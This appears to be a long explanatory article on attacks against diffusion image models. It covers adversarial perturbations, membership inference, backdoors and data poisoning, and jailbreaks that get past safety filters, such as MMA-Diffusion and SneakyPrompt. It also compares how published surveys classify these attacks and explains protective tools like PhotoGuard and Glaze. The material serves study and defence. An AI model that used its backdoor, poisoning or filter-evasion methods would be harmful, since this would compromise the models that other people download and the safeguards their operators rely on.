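# Attacks on diffusion image models: adversarial inputs, membership inference, backdoors and multimodal threats

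## How diffusion image models work and where an attacker can reach them

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, a user types a description, called the prompt, and the system turns noise into a picture that fits it. Many of these systems also edit existing photographs, and researchers have applied diffusion to sound, 3D shapes and biological data.

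Some attackers alter a prompt or photograph so that the model's output goes wrong, some try to find out which pictures a developer trained on, and some hide unwanted behaviour in a model that strangers will download. In *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, Truong, Dang and Le (2024) attribute much of this vulnerability to how developers train and share models. Developers train on huge collections from open sources, which may contain tampered examples, and publish finished models on open platforms, where attackers can just as easily publish manipulated ones. The same techniques can protect people. For example, an artist can add a faint, computed change to a painting so that a model trained on it fails to copy the style.

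### Noising and denoising

The developer of a diffusion model mixes random noise into clean images and trains a neural network, called the denoiser, to predict that noise. Once the network does this well at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and gradually remove it to produce a new image.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, divided the spoiling into 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the image values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of the added noise, β_t, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because they combine into a single equation for the noisy image x_t at step t:

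x_t = sqrt(ā_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ā_t) ε

Here x_0 is the clean image and ε is the noise, one random number for each value in the image. The quantity ā_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, and it determines how much of the original image remains. It starts close to 1 and ends close to 0.

Ho and colleagues rescale brightness from 0–255 to the range −1 to 1, so a pixel of brightness 204 becomes 0.6. Around step 206 of their schedule, ā_t is about 0.64, so √ā_t is about 0.8 and √(1 − ā_t) is about 0.6. If the random draw for this pixel is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18, a brightness of about 150. By step 1,000 the multiplier on the original pixel has fallen to about 0.006, which leaves almost nothing of the picture.

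The denoiser, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number. Training adjusts its weights θ to make this loss small:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

The E stands for an average over images, steps and noise draws. If the denoiser predicts −0.4 for the pixel above, it is off by 0.1, and the pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. The denoiser relies on the surrounding pixels, since the single value 0.18 is not enough to determine the noise. Its noise prediction also gives a prediction of the clean image, because the forward equation can be solved for the clean pixel: (0.18 − 0.6 × (−0.4)) / 0.8 = 0.525, a brightness of 194, while the true value is 204. The size of this error affects privacy as well as image quality. A network often makes smaller errors on pictures from its training set than on new ones, and an attacker who can measure the difference learns something about the training set.

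To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise as x_1000 and repeats one update, from t = 1,000 down to 1:

x_(t−1) = (1 / sqrt(α_t)) × (x_t − ((1 − α_t) / sqrt(1 − ā_t)) × ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

In this equation α_t is 1 − β_t, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. Each update subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the same trained denoiser also works without fresh noise, so a given starting noise always leads to the same image. This deterministic method, DDIM sampling, can skip steps and ran 10 to 50 times faster than the sampler above.

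Recent models replace the older denoiser, a convolutional network called U-Net, with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They also replace the older noising scheme with flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_σ = (1 − σ) x_0 + σ ε, and trains the network to predict the difference ε − x_0. The versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image used in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) all follow this newer design.

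### From a prompt to a picture

Running a denoiser over every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran it in a compressed space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An image encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers called the latent. The denoiser works on the latent, and an image decoder turns the result back into pixels. The equations stay the same, with the latent z in place of the image x.

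Stable Diffusion is the best-known latent diffusion model. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, which released the model, states that the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers for each position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values, while its latent holds 16,384 and loses some detail. Rombach and colleagues note that developers need to train the encoder only once and can reuse it for many diffusion models. This saves money, but those models then share any weaknesses the encoder has.

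The text encoder splits a prompt such as "a red car in the snow" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that depends on both the token and its neighbours. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers left this encoder unchanged while they trained the rest of the model. Newer systems often use a much larger language model instead. For example, Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*).

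Commercial services often use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, adding detail, before the text encoder receives it. When Abdulrahman and colleagues tested such a rewriter on prompts whose content the system has to infer, such as idioms, the share of requirements that the images met rose from 37.7% to 50.8%. Rewriting also complicates attacks, because a carefully chosen string of characters may never reach the encoder as the attacker typed it.

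The text then enters the denoiser through cross-attention, a type of layer that Rombach and colleagues built into the U-Net at several depths:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / sqrt(d)) V

Each position in the latent supplies a query Q, and each token supplies a key K and a value V. Multiplying queries by keys scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by sqrt(d), where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. A position where the car door belongs might put 0.6 of its weight on "car", 0.3 on "red" and 0.1 on everything else, and would then take in the tokens' values in those proportions. The training loss becomes E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ], where y is the prompt and τ the text encoder.

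A prompt affects the picture only through the numbers the text encoder produces from it. Those numbers can change a lot after an edit that looks trivial to a reader, and barely change after one that looks large.

Most systems also use classifier-free guidance to make images follow the prompt more closely. During part of the training of Stable Diffusion v1-4, CompVis left out the text for 10% of examples, so the denoiser learned to work both with and without a prompt. At generation time, the sampler runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

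After the last denoising step, the decoder produces the image and a safety filter checks it. According to *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's text for Stable Diffusion's model card, the filter compares the image with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, each with a hand-set weight, and the developers keep the list hidden to make reverse-engineering harder. The filter plays no part in denoising. In the public release, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, it has its own folder, separate from those for the text encoder, the U-Net and the image encoder and decoder. Anyone who runs the model at home can leave out the filter or replace any other part with an altered copy.

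### Training, personalization and shared weights

Developers train these systems in stages. The first and most expensive is pre-training on a very large dataset. CompVis pre-trained Stable Diffusion v1-1 for 237,000 steps on small images with English captions from LAION, a public index of pictures on the web. It then trained the model for another 194,000 steps on larger images from a set of 170 million. CompVis took no extra measures to remove duplicates and reports "some degree of memorization" of images that appear more than once.

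Fine-tuning continues training the same model on a smaller dataset. After pre-training, for example, the Qwen Team used supervised fine-tuning on selected high-quality images, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Its data pipeline removes duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, and pictures that match their captions poorly, so a tampered example would have to pass all these filters. The team also uses feedback from users of the deployed system to choose new training data, which gives outsiders a slight, indirect influence on later versions.

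Personalization fine-tunes a model on a handful of pictures to teach it one person, object or style. DreamBooth, a standard method, needs about three to five images (*Text-to-Image Synthesis*, 2024). The user pairs each image with a prompt that contains a rare identifier and the name of the class, such as "a [V] dog", and trains the model until the identifier produces that particular dog. *DreamTuner* (2023) notes that this kind of fine-tuning can change all the weights, including those of the text encoder, and that the training set also includes ordinary pictures of the class so that the model can still generate other dogs.

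*An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which leaves the model unchanged. It searches for a new "pseudo-word", a list of numbers in the space where the text encoder represents words, that makes the model draw a chosen subject. The pseudo-word fits in a tiny file and can be used in ordinary sentences.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between the two in size. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, stored as two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, but a rank-4 correction needs only 8,000, so LoRA files are small and easy to share. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained a LoRA for the text encoder of one Stable Diffusion model and found that it also worked, without retraining, in a larger Stable Diffusion model and in a FLUX model that used the same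 encoder. They trained it to make images follow prompts better, but a LoRA that makes harmful changes could transfer the same way.

People share all of this on public sites, especially Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download a model. They keep downloading old versions for years. Hugging Face's counter showed 69,003 downloads in a single month for Stable Diffusion v1-1, an early release soon followed by later checkpoints. A user who downloads a popular model or a LoRA usually has no record of the data behind it and no practical way to inspect what its millions of weights do.

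### What the attacker can see and what the attacker can change

Descriptions of an attack often conflate how much of the model the attacker can observe with which part of the system the attacker can alter.

Truong and colleagues divide attackers into three levels by what they can observe, and *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels in nearly the same words. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, architecture and code, as does anyone who downloads an open release. A grey-box attacker can read the denoiser's intermediate outputs at each step but not the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the finished images, like an ordinary customer of an online service. Both surveys call black-box access the hardest and most realistic setting.

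The grey-box level is somewhat artificial, since an attacker who can interrupt the denoising loop usually has the weights too. Grey-box access would fit a service that exposed the loop but kept the network private. Access can also differ between parts of the model. If a closed service uses a public text encoder, an attacker can study that encoder in full and treat only the denoiser as a black box.

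What the attacker can change depends on their position in the life of the model.

| What the attacker changes | Where it enters | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text encoder | Any user |
| Input image | Image encoder, when someone edits a picture or personalizes a model with it | The user, or whoever made or posted the picture |
| Starting noise | First denoising step | Anyone who runs the model, or a user of a service that accepts it |
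| Training data | Pre-training or fine-tuning | Anyone whose pictures a developer collects |
| Training procedure | Loss, noising scheme or training code | Whoever trains the model |
| Released weights | The downloaded file | Anyone who uploads an altered copy |

How much someone knows about a model doesn't determine how much they can control. An artist who wants to protect a painting may know every weight of a public image encoder and still control only the painting. Someone who posts altered pictures for a web crawler to pick up may never see the model that trains on them. In that case, the main limit is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Fifty pictures are 0.5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but a tiny fraction of LAION.

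The type of control an attacker has also determines who is harmed. A bad prompt spoils one person's output, while altered weights affect everyone who downloads them and every application built on them.

### Four families of attack

Surveys draw the borders differently, but four names recur.

An adversarial attack makes a small, computed change, called a perturbation, to an image or prompt so that a sound model produces the wrong output. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves normally again once the altered input is removed.

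In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given example, such as a patient's scan, was in its training data. The attack works to the extent that the model responds differently to examples it trained on (members) than to other examples (non-members).

A backdoor attack alters a model so that a particular input, the trigger, makes it produce an output the attacker chose in advance, the backdoor target. Attackers have planted backdoors through the training data, the text encoder and the noising process. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary use rarely reveals the backdoor.

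Multimodal threats use text and images together against systems that handle both. Each can change the effect of the other, so a filter that checks them separately may miss the attack.

Data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples, spans more than one category in this list. It can plant a backdoor, and it can also damage what a model has learned about a subject, which affects every user and requires no trigger.

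### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that have the intended effect. If 87 of 100 altered prompts produce the picture the attacker wanted, the rate is 87%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attack that works 30% of the time has a success rate of 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if the researcher allows five independent tries per prompt and counts the prompt as a success when any try works. The rate also depends on how the pictures are judged, because an automatic classifier and a human viewer may disagree about whether the effect is there.

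The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. It passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the averages and spread of the resulting features. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The full measure covers 2,048 features and accounts for the correlations between them.

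An attacker who plants a backdoor wants FID to stay low on ordinary inputs, because a visible drop in quality would reveal the tampering. FID scores are comparable only if they use the same reference images. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, when they compared its output with the training images, and 5.24 with the test images. FID also measures a whole set of images, so a model can score well and still produce a terrible image for one rare input.

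Membership tests need other measures, because they give each image a score instead of producing a picture. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

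AUC averages over all pairs of members and non-members, so it can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a test scores 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The training set contained many copies of 100 of the members, and these score above every non-member, while the other 900 score just as non-members do. The AUC is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But if the threshold is set so that the test wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, or 10 images, it catches all 100 duplicated images and about 9 of the other members. The true-positive rate is then 10.9% at a 1% false-positive rate, which shows that the test identifies about a tenth of the members with few mistakes.

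Even that figure holds only if members and non-members are equally common. If only 1 in 100 suspected images is a member, the same test on 10,000 images flags about 11 members and 99 non-members, so about nine in ten flagged images are not members.

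## How published surveys classify the attacks

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Truong and colleagues name four threats to diffusion models: adversarial attacks, membership inference, backdoors and "various multimodal threats". In the body, they sort the attacks into three groups and spread the multimodal ones among them. The journal version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025.

MMA-Diffusion attacks two filters, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the finished image. Truong and colleagues call it multi-modal and classify it as an adversarial attack. They classify BadT2I, whose developers describe their method as "multimodal data poisoning", as a backdoor attack. CLiD is one of the membership inference tests and measures how much an image's caption helps the denoiser predict the noise.

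Multimodal attacks appear in every group because the four categories are defined by different properties. Membership inference is defined by what the attacker wants to find out. Backdoor and adversarial attacks are defined by method. A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a model, while an adversarial attack perturbs the input to an intact one. Multimodal attacks are defined by their route into the system, which an attacker can use with any aim and any method. Truong and colleagues also call a diffusion model multi-modal whenever a condition such as text steers it. By that usage, almost every attack on Stable Diffusion is multimodal, which makes the term too broad to distinguish between them.

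### Forty attacks in three groups

The three groups contain 40 works, and Truong and colleagues subdivide each group by a different criterion. They sort backdoors by whether the denoiser, the text encoder or a personalization method carries them. They sort adversarial attacks by the input that the attacker perturbs, and membership inference attacks by what the attacker can see. Their backdoor table has no column for the attacker's access, so readers can't use it to find backdoors that work without knowledge of the model.

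The backdoor table does record what the attacker alters. In all ten works the attacker alters the training data, in seven also the loss function, and in four of those seven the noising process as well. Later in the preprint, however, Truong and colleagues write that backdoor attackers "must modify the diffusion processes, loss function, and training data", which contradicts their table. The difference matters because an attacker who alters only the data doesn't have to run the training. An attack called SBD, for example, needs only captioned images that each share one feature with a copyrighted character, such as the shape of its tail. A model fine-tuned on these images can draw a near copy of the character when a prompt lists all the features.

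An attack marked only for training data may require more than access to that data. BAGM, which makes a model draw one company's coffee whenever a prompt mentions coffee, has only that mark, but in its two deeper versions the attacker fine-tunes the text encoder or the denoiser and so must control the training run.

Truong and colleagues also write that backdoors cause a "significant downgrade" in a model's ordinary outputs. This fits poorly with their account of TrojDiff, one of the ten works. TrojDiff had an attack success rate above 99% and raised FID by 0.20, an increase they call insignificant.

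The adversarial table lists 17 works. Nine alter the prompt, four alter an input image, and four alter images used for fine-tuning. Six of the eight image methods are meant to protect people, so calling a method an "adversarial attack" in this literature doesn't imply that its user means harm.

Of the 13 works on membership inference, four use only finished images, four use the denoiser's intermediate outputs, four need the whole model, and one tests both black-box and white-box access.

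Truong and colleagues name two research gaps that work in their own tables had already begun to fill. They write that no study has examined the privacy of fine-tuned diffusion models, but one of the 13 membership inference works they list is Pang and Wang's *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*. They also write that nobody has attacked a diffusion model through several kinds of input at once. This seems to conflict with their description of MMA-Diffusion as a multi-modal attack, although their table lists only the prompt as its target.

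### The same attacks under other headings

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers only attacks through the prompt. It classifies each attack by whether it is targeted, whether the attacker knows the model's internals, and whether the change affects characters, words or whole sentences. In an untargeted attack, a small change to the prompt makes the image differ from what the user asked for. In a targeted attack, the attacker gets past a safeguard and obtains content that it should block.

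They then divide the targeted attacks by the kind of safeguard. External safeguards check the prompt or the finished image. Internal safeguards change the model or its denoising process so that it no longer draws a certain concept. The third kind protects closed services such as Midjourney, and the attacker doesn't know how it works.

Truong and colleagues use "targeted" in a different sense. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu developed an attack that adds five characters to the end of a prompt. The untargeted version disrupts the picture, while the targeted version removes one chosen object, such as the dog from a picture of a cat and a dog. Zhang and colleagues classify both versions as untargeted because the attack isn't meant to defeat a safeguard. They classify another attack, RIATIG, as targeted, although its "forbidden" content is harmless material that stands in for what a real filter would block.

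Wei and colleagues published a broader scheme in September 2025, with six headings: privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. They put adversarial attacks under robustness, and backdoors and jailbreaks under safety. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content its operator forbids. They distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial attacks by the result, which is an unsafe picture rather than an incorrect one. Two attacks that use the same search method on the same text encoder could therefore fall under different headings because the attackers wanted different pictures.

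Wei and colleagues don't apply this rule consistently. AdvI2I, an attack that perturbs an input image so that the model produces unsafe content, would be a jailbreak by their definition, but they list it under robustness. Their last heading covers hallucination, where a model generates things that don't match its instructions or the real data. Hallucination doesn't require an attacker, but the table for it still has a column for the attacker's knowledge, and they enter "black-box" there for a method of scoring images and for an analysis of why hallucinations occur.

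*On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both diffusion models and large language models under four headings: privacy, security, fairness and responsibility.

Five attacks show how much classification depends on the scheme: MMA-Diffusion, the five-character attack, Carlini and colleagues' work on recovering training images, the membership test SecMI, and BadDiffusion, a backdoor in the denoising process.

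| Attack | Truong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-character attack | Adversarial, through the prompt; white-box | Untargeted, word-level; white-box | Robustness: adversarial; grey-box |
| MMA-Diffusion | Adversarial, through the prompt; white-box | Targeted, against external safeguards; white-box | Safety: jailbreak; white-box and black-box |
| Carlini and colleagues | Membership inference; white-box | Outside the scope | Privacy: training data extraction; white-box and black-box |
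| SecMI | Membership inference; grey-box | Outside the scope | Privacy: membership inference; grey-box |
| BadDiffusion | Backdoor in the denoiser; alters data, loss and noising process | Outside the scope | Safety: backdoor; white-box |

Wei and colleagues classify MMA-Diffusion as a jailbreak rather than an adversarial attack because they sort it by the pictures it produces. They do the same with SneakyPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to find replacement words that a filter doesn't catch. The surveys also classify Carlini and colleagues' work differently, because it covers both recovering training images and testing for membership, and each survey lists it under only one of the two.

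The two surveys agree on which family SecMI and BadDiffusion each belong to, but they record different details about BadDiffusion. Wei and colleagues label all five of their backdoor works white-box, which doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Truong and colleagues' details are more useful because they give each altered component its own column, which at least separates an attack on the training data from one that also needs a rewritten loss function.

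Some attacks do not fit neatly into any of the three schemes. Nightshade uses altered training images to damage what a model learns about a concept. It differs from a backdoor because it has no trigger, and from an ordinary adversarial attack because it changes the model's weights. None of the three surveys includes it in its classification.

### Disagreements about access

The surveys disagree more often about what an attacker needs to know than about which family an attack belongs to. Truong and colleagues mark RIATIG as white-box in their table, but write in the text that it works in black-box settings, without the model's parameters or any other information. Zhang and colleagues also class it as black-box, which fits its method. RIATIG uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many random variations of a prompt, keeps those whose images come closest to the target and varies them again. This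 requires the finished images but not gradients, which an attacker with the model's weights can use to work out how to change an input. Reclassifying RIATIG as black-box changes the counts in the adversarial table from 14 white-box and three black-box attacks to 13 and four.

Truong and colleagues also reverse RIATIG's constraint. They say the attack looks for a prompt totally different from the original that still yields a similar picture, but then write that the distance between the two prompts must stay below a threshold, which would force the prompts to be alike. Zhang and colleagues describe the constraint as making the prompts' meanings diverge.

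There is a similar slip in the preprint's account of the five-character attack. Truong and colleagues write that the untargeted version minimizes the difference between the encodings of the original and altered prompts. Their formula minimizes the cosine similarity, which has the opposite effect:

min cos(τ(c), τ(c ⊕ δ))

Here τ is the text encoder, c the prompt and δ the added characters. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a lower value means the altered prompt's encoding is further from the original's. The formula is the sensible version and matches the account by Zhang and colleagues.

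The surveys also disagree about that attack's access level. Truong and colleagues call it white-box, as do Zhang and colleagues, while Wei and colleagues call it grey-box and note that it needs the CLIP text encoder. Neither label quite fits. Wei and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who reads the denoiser's intermediate outputs, but this attack doesn't use the denoiser. The attacker needs only the whole text encoder, which is public, and none of the scale's three levels describes that kind of access.

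In other cases one survey's label is more accurate. MFA perturbs an input image to raise the average value of the noise that the denoiser predicts, and it concentrates on the most vulnerable denoising steps. Wei and colleagues label it black-box, but an attacker who saw only finished images couldn't measure predictions at single steps, so Truong and colleagues' white-box label fits better. Their label also fits better for SAGE, a search for natural-sounding prompts that make a model draw the wrong thing. Wei and colleagues call SAGE black-box, yet they list vanishing gradients among its limitations, a problem that arises only when the attacker computes gradients through the model.

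Tang and colleagues' membership test applies a separate threshold to each image. Truong and colleagues label it grey-box because it starts from the same error measure as SecMI and needs the model's intermediate outputs. Wei and colleagues label it both white-box and black-box.

These labels affect how readers judge risk. Someone who wants to know which attacks threaten a closed commercial service would naturally filter for "black-box". In Wei and colleagues' tables, that search would return MFA and SAGE, which need access to the model's internals. In Truong and colleagues' table, it would miss RIATIG. Checking what an attack's algorithm computes is safer than relying on its label.

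### Errors about coverage

Wei and colleagues compare the topics covered by their survey and three earlier ones in a table. They wrongly mark Truong and colleagues' preprint as covering neither text-to-image models nor jailbreaks. Text-to-image generation is a main application of six of the ten backdoor works in the preprint, and nine of its adversarial attacks alter prompts. Two of the nine works in Wei and colleagues' jailbreak table, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, also appear in the preprint's adversarial table as methods for generating unsafe images.

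They also wrongly mark Zhang and colleagues as not covering jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues devote most of their account of attacks to ways of getting past safeguards, but they call these "targeted attacks", so a reader who searched their survey for "jailbreak" could easily miss that it covers the subject.

Wei and colleagues are right that Truong and colleagues don't cover fairness, hallucination, prompt theft or the recovery of training images. But they go too far in calling copyright "unexplored" in the earlier survey, because Truong and colleagues describe several methods artists can use to protect their work, as well as the SBD attack, which is designed to make a model infringe copyright.

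Wei and colleagues' entries on copyright are muddled. They write that research on model extraction (copying a diffusion model through repeated queries) is lacking, but the model-extraction row of their table lists a method for recovering the prompt behind a picture, which they discuss in the text under prompt stealing. VA3, an attack that raises the chance of infringing output over a series of queries, appears in their table of adversarial attacks and in the text on prompt stealing, although it doesn't steal prompts. Category totals taken from these tables would depend on how such works were placed.

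### What the number of papers measures

A survey can show that an attack has been published, what its developers assumed and which models they tested it on, but not how often anyone uses it outside a laboratory or how well it would work against a current product.

Zhang and colleagues explain their selection more fully than the other surveys do. They chose papers from leading conferences on artificial intelligence and security, and added preprints submitted before 1 June 2024, which they picked by hand for quality and novelty. Their collection has 14 automated targeted attacks and only three untargeted ones, from which they infer that safety is the dominant concern. This is a reasonable inference about researchers, but it doesn't show that deliberate attacks on safeguards cause more trouble than ordinary typing errors, which users make constantly and which also change the generated image.

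The counts also reflect which models are convenient to study. Zhang and colleagues observe that most attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion, which is open and widely deployed. In Wei and colleagues' table of adversarial attacks, nearly every target is a version of Stable Diffusion, and none is a newer system such as FLUX or Qwen-Image. Jailbreak research is the main exception. Seven of the nine jailbreak works in Wei and colleagues' tables use only black-box access, and several target closed services such as DALL·E 3. The evidence about commercial systems is therefore strongest for attacks that try to produce forbidden pictures, and much weaker for other attacks. Wei and colleagues also warn that white-box methods usually perform poorly on commercial models whose inner workings are hidden.

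Scores copied into a survey table can also look more comparable than they are. Truong and colleagues report that one black-box membership test reached over 97% accuracy on non-members. Its developers took the members from LAION-Face, a collection of face pictures, and the non-members from two other collections. A classifier could score well by learning how the collections differ, without detecting which images the model had trained on. Truong and colleagues do add a caution about another test, which reached an AUC above 0.99. Its developers used the model's own output in place of members and an outside dataset in place of non-members, so the result may not carry over to other data. Wei and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's main limitations. Without such benchmarks, nobody can rank attacks by the scores in their papers.

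The lack of reported real-world cases is weak evidence about whether these attacks happen. Users of a backdoored model may never notice the backdoor, and a membership inference test does not change the model. Jailbreaks are easier to notice because they produce images that people can see and share.

### Attacks made with diffusion models

A separate line of research uses diffusion models to attack other systems. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks in which a diffusion model produces the harmful input for a language model or an image classifier. It also covers jailbreaks of models that handle both images and text, and the use of diffusion models to clean suspicious inputs. The survey identifies four research communities with different vocabularies, threat models and benchmarks, although methods now pass between them.

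The phrase "diffusion attack" can mean an attack on a diffusion model or an attack that uses one. The two differ in which system the attacker wants to fail. When someone uses a diffusion model to generate a picture that a classifier misreads, the diffusion model works as intended and the classifier makes the mistake. The main defence is to improve the classifier. Retraining the diffusion model would achieve little, since the attacker could keep using an old copy. Wei and colleagues blur this distinction in their discussion of applications, where they list noise generated by diffusion models to mislead surveillance systems among the risks of using these models in surveillance.

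Attacks on purification are a borderline case. A purifier uses a diffusion model to add noise to a suspicious image and then remove it, which is meant to eliminate any perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier must therefore defeat the diffusion model first. Truong and colleagues point out that defeating it could disable the whole security system around it. *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risks of using diffusion models for protection. The method places such work among attacks on diffusion models, but the damage falls on the classifier and whoever relies on its answers.

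## PhotoGuard and Glaze: image changes that disrupt editing and imitation

PhotoGuard and Glaze are programs that add a faint perturbation to a picture before its owner publishes it. PhotoGuard is meant to disrupt later edits made with a diffusion model, and Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Both appeared in February 2023. At that time, someone with about 20 of an artist's works and a cheap graphics card could fine-tune Stable Diffusion to imitate that artist in under 20 minutes.

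Both tools are adversarial attacks, because they perturb an input to make someone else's model fail. The photographer or painter is the attacker, and the target is the model used by someone who wants to fake a photograph or copy a style. A forger can therefore use any of the defenses that researchers have spent years developing to protect models from adversarial inputs.

### PhotoGuard's two objectives

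Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced PhotoGuard in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. It exploits the fact that a latent diffusion editor uses a photo x only through its latent, E(x), where E is the image encoder. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on the same problem, writes such an editor as f(x) = g(E(x)), where g is the part that follows the encoder. If a perturbed photo had exactly the same latent as a plain grey image, g would receive the same input for both, and the user would get an edit of a grey image.

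An exact match is out of reach when the perturbation δ has to stay small, so PhotoGuard brings the two latents as close together as it can:

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖², subject to |δ_i| ≤ η for every i

Here x_target is the grey image, i indexes all the colour values in the photo, and the budget η is the most that any one value may change. This version, the encoder attack, doesn't run the denoiser or use the prompt.

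The prompt therefore still works. Salman and colleagues took a photo of two men watching tennis and asked the model to show them at a wedding. With the encoder attack in place, the result had visible flaws, but it still showed two men in wedding suits. Their second version treats the entire editor as one function and aims at the finished picture:

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², with the same limit on δ

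This end-to-end version, which Salman and colleagues call the diffusion attack, removed the wedding suits as well. It takes much more computation because the program has to trace how each colour value affects the output through every denoising step. Tracing every step exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre graphics card, so they traced the effect through only a few.

### Projected gradient descent and the budget

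PhotoGuard solves both problems with projected gradient descent, the standard method for computing adversarial perturbations. It repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
2. Move every value by one fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
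3. Move any value that has gone beyond the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.

A budget of 8/255 means that each red, green and blue value, on the 0 to 255 scale, can change by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If each step is 2 levels and the gradient keeps pointing towards a darker value, four steps take it to 112. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 112. Salman and colleagues used twice that budget, 16/255, with steps of 2/255 and 200 repetitions.

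Changes this small have a large effect because they all move the loss in the same direction. If changing each of the 786,432 color values in a 512 by 512 image moved the loss by one unit, changes with the right signs would move it by 786,432 units in total. The same changes with random signs would mostly cancel, typically leaving about sqrt(786,432), or 887 units. Random noise of the same strength is therefore a useful control, because it shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the changes alone.

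Salman and colleagues used random noise as a control for their two attacks. They made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion v1.5, once from the original photos and once from altered copies, and measured the FID between the two sets of results. A higher FID means the perturbation changed the edits more, which is better for the photographer. The FID was 82.57 for random noise, 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the end-to-end attack. Sixty images are very few for FID, which probably inflates all three numbers, but the other similarity measures they report give the same order.

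The test also favored PhotoGuard because Salman and colleagues looked for a starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the original photo, then reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a determined forger would try many starting noises on the protected copy. They also warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo might remove the protection, and that it might not work on future models.

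### Glaze's restyled target

A grey target suits a photographer who wants every edit to fail. It suits a painter less well. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Glaze* that such a target spends the budget on everything in the picture, including the shapes and positions of objects, when the artist only needs to hide the style. Nobody has a formula that separates style from content, so they get around the problem with a second picture. Glaze uses a style-transfer model Ω to repaint the artwork x in a different style T, for example as a Van Gogh, while keeping the same subject and layout. It then moves the features of the original towards those of the repainted copy:

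minimize ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ is a feature extractor, such as Stable Diffusion's image encoder. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, the perturbation mostly changes style. A model fine-tuned on many pictures perturbed this way should learn to connect the artist's name with a blend of the real style and T.

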